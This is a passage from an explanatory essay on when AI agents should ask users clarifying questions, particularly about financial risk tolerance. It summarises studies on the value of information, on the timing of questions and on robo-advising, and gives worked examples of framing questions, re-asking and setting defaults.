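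| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost of asking, the model did worse than the best alternative, which was never to ask. An agent with accurate probabilities should do at least as well as that on average, so the model probably overestimated the value of the answers. An agent that asks about risk tolerance could make the same mistake, because it also has to guess how common different attitudes are.

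A user can often correct an agent after it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that accounts for this by comparing the value of asking with the value of acting now and perhaps being corrected. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when the simulated user could correct it, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. Giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think mostly made them ask less, without a consistent gain in accuracy.

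REVOIR also planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. It satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles were among its examples and 56% for new users. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%. A model trained to ask questions in this task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and no real users took part.

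*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang 2026) models several agents that share one user's attention. Each agent can search old records for missing information, ask the user, or work on other parts of its task. An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. It should also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The order in which the user should answer questions depends on everything in the queue, and in one example adding a third task reverses the order of the first two.

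Their method reduced average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three simple rules, such as always asking without searching first. The test used 864 computer-generated sets of tasks in which every answer was correct, no agent could act on a guess, and each question served only one task. If a single answer about risk tolerance would settle choices in several tasks, the agent should ask for it earlier than this model implies.

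An answer also becomes less useful as an agent commits to a plan. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing part at different points. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded for two sets of tasks.

| When the agent got the missing part | Goal, tool-use tasks | Goal, coding tasks | Constraint, coding tasks |
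|---|---|---|---|
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 86% | 81% |
| After 30% | 50% | 81% | 74% |
| After 50% | 44% | 67% | 74% |
| After 90% | 39% | 71% | 68% |
| Never | 40% | 46% | 56% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying a goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a task. But in their tool-use tests, clarifying the goal at 30% still gave about a quarter of the original benefit, and in their coding tests it gave a large benefit even at 90%. In their tests on office tasks, the timing of goal clarification made no reliable difference. The samples were small, with the tool-use figures for goals based on 18 combinations of task and model.

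Models left to themselves asked late or not at all. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Tests with risk tolerance itself

These four studies concern unclear requests in general, and none tests a question about risk tolerance. With the requests they study, the user usually knows what she wants and the researchers can check whether she got it. A user may not know her own risk attitude, however, and a good or bad result doesn't show whether the agent judged that attitude correctly.

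*Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to applying the rule to risk attitudes. In its model, an automated adviser either picks a portfolio using its current estimate of the investor's risk aversion or asks her to pick one, which takes her time. The adviser learns more slowly if her choices are inconsistent. In simulations, it did better than an investor who always chose for herself, even when choosing took her no time, because it averaged out her mistakes. This result assumes that her choices are right on average, and the paper did not test the adviser with real investors.

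In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), people answered a language model's questions on behalf of an investor they had read about. The model asked questions until it had covered a fixed list of topics, including acceptable risk, regardless of whether an answer would change its advice.

The most direct evidence comes from *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). In a US survey, the same people chose one of four statements about financial risk twice, two years apart. The second time, 41% chose a different statement. The researchers then gave seven current language models 200 of these households' profiles, with the earlier answer and a new one that was one level away. A scripted client either said the new answer was a mistake or confirmed the change was deliberate.

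| What the adviser did | Change in recommended stocks after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advised at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Advised after a warning that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Asked one clarifying question first | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning made the models respond less to both mistakes and real changes, while the question let them tell the two apart. But the client's replies were perfectly clear, and the researchers supplied the question, so the test doesn't show that a model would know when to ask it.

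An adviser that can't ask could give the answer less weight. In the survey, the two answers had a correlation of 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in answers. A standard formula for measurement error then gives a weight of (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 0.33, so a one-level change in the answer should move the adviser's estimate by a third of a level. The weight should be higher if some of the differences between the two answers reflected real changes in attitude. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have. This assumes that their response to an answer described as very reliable shows how much a real difference in attitude would change their advice.

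Discounting a client's answer can also mean overriding what they want. In another test, the warning raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for people who had said they would take no financial risk at all. That corrects the advice if the client misspoke but ignores their wishes if they were serious, and a single answer isn't enough to tell whether they meant it.

### What to ask

If an agent asks "How cautious are you?", the user has to guess what it will do with her answer. A question about a concrete trade-off is easier to answer: "I can put this $10,000 where it will be worth $10,400 in a year, or where it has an even chance of being worth $12,000 or $9,500. Which would you prefer?"

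The amounts in the question should separate people for whom the agent would choose differently. For the three principals, asking whether they would take a sure 35 over the gamble is worth the full 3.33, because only the very cautious one would say yes. Asking with a sure 45 is worth 2.67, because the slightly cautious principal would say yes too. Asking with a sure 20 is worth nothing, because all three would gamble.

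Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, propose a similar approach for automated investment advice. The client sees the possible gains and losses of one investment at a time, with their probabilities, and rates how well it suits her. She can also say whether it is too bold or too cautious. The adviser then adjusts its estimate of what suits her and offers another investment, until she is satisfied. Wang and Wong prove that, under their assumptions, the adviser becomes increasingly likely to make an acceptable recommendation, even if her ratings contain errors. They haven't tested the approach with users.

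An investment agent should also ask about the user's risk capacity, unless it can find this in her records. The timing matters too because, as Ross and Lo point out, investors tend to overstate their risk tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses.

### When an answer expires

An agent can also use the rule to decide when to ask again. Suppose the principal has said that he is risk-neutral, and each year there is a 10% chance that he permanently becomes very cautious. If the agent keeps gambling for him, a truthful new answer is worth 1.0 after one year, 1.9 after two and 2.7 after three. If the burden of asking is 2 on the same scale, the agent should wait three years when only one choice depends on the answer, but only one year when ten separate choices do.

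Asking very often can make an agent's judgment of risk tolerance worse, even if the user doesn't mind. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019) describes clients who exaggerate their caution after the market falls, so an adviser that asks constantly picks up their passing moods. A new job, a house purchase or a much larger sum is a better reason to ask than a recent change in prices.

If the user's circumstances haven't changed, the agent can average her new and old answers rather than replace the old one. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that three comparable questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, would together have a reliability of 0.73. If the answers differ sharply, the agent should ask whether she has changed her mind.

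Risk tolerance that shapes a whole plan, such as how to invest for retirement, resembles a goal, so the agent should ask about it before starting. A limit on a single purchase is more like a constraint, so the agent can probably ask about it later, before it spends the money.

### Acting before an answer, or without one

Acting first is sometimes better than asking. Suppose the agent can place the gamble and notify the principal, who can cancel before the coin falls but loses 3 if he does. Only the very cautious principal would cancel, so acting first loses him 1 on average. If being asked a question would lose him 2, the agent should act first. But if he would miss half of these notices until it was too late, acting first would lose him 2.17 on average, and the agent should ask and wait. An agent can therefore book a refundable hotel without asking, but it should treat an investment as reversible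 only if the user is likely to see the notice before she can lose much.

Users may also not answer in time. If only half do, the average benefit of asking the three-principals question falls from 3.33 to 1.67, assuming truthful answers, and the question still interrupts those who don't reply. While it waits, the agent should do the work that doesn't depend on the answer and look for evidence in earlier choices. When time runs out, it has to make the best choice it can without an answer.

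The agent shouldn't treat silence as consent to a risk, because the user may not have seen the message. It can make silence less ambiguous by stating its plan in the question: "If I don't hear from you by Friday, I'll leave the money in your savings account." If a loss would be hard to reverse, the plan should keep the user's options open. Such a plan works only for a short time, so a retirement saver who never replies needs a long-term default, as in US pension plans.
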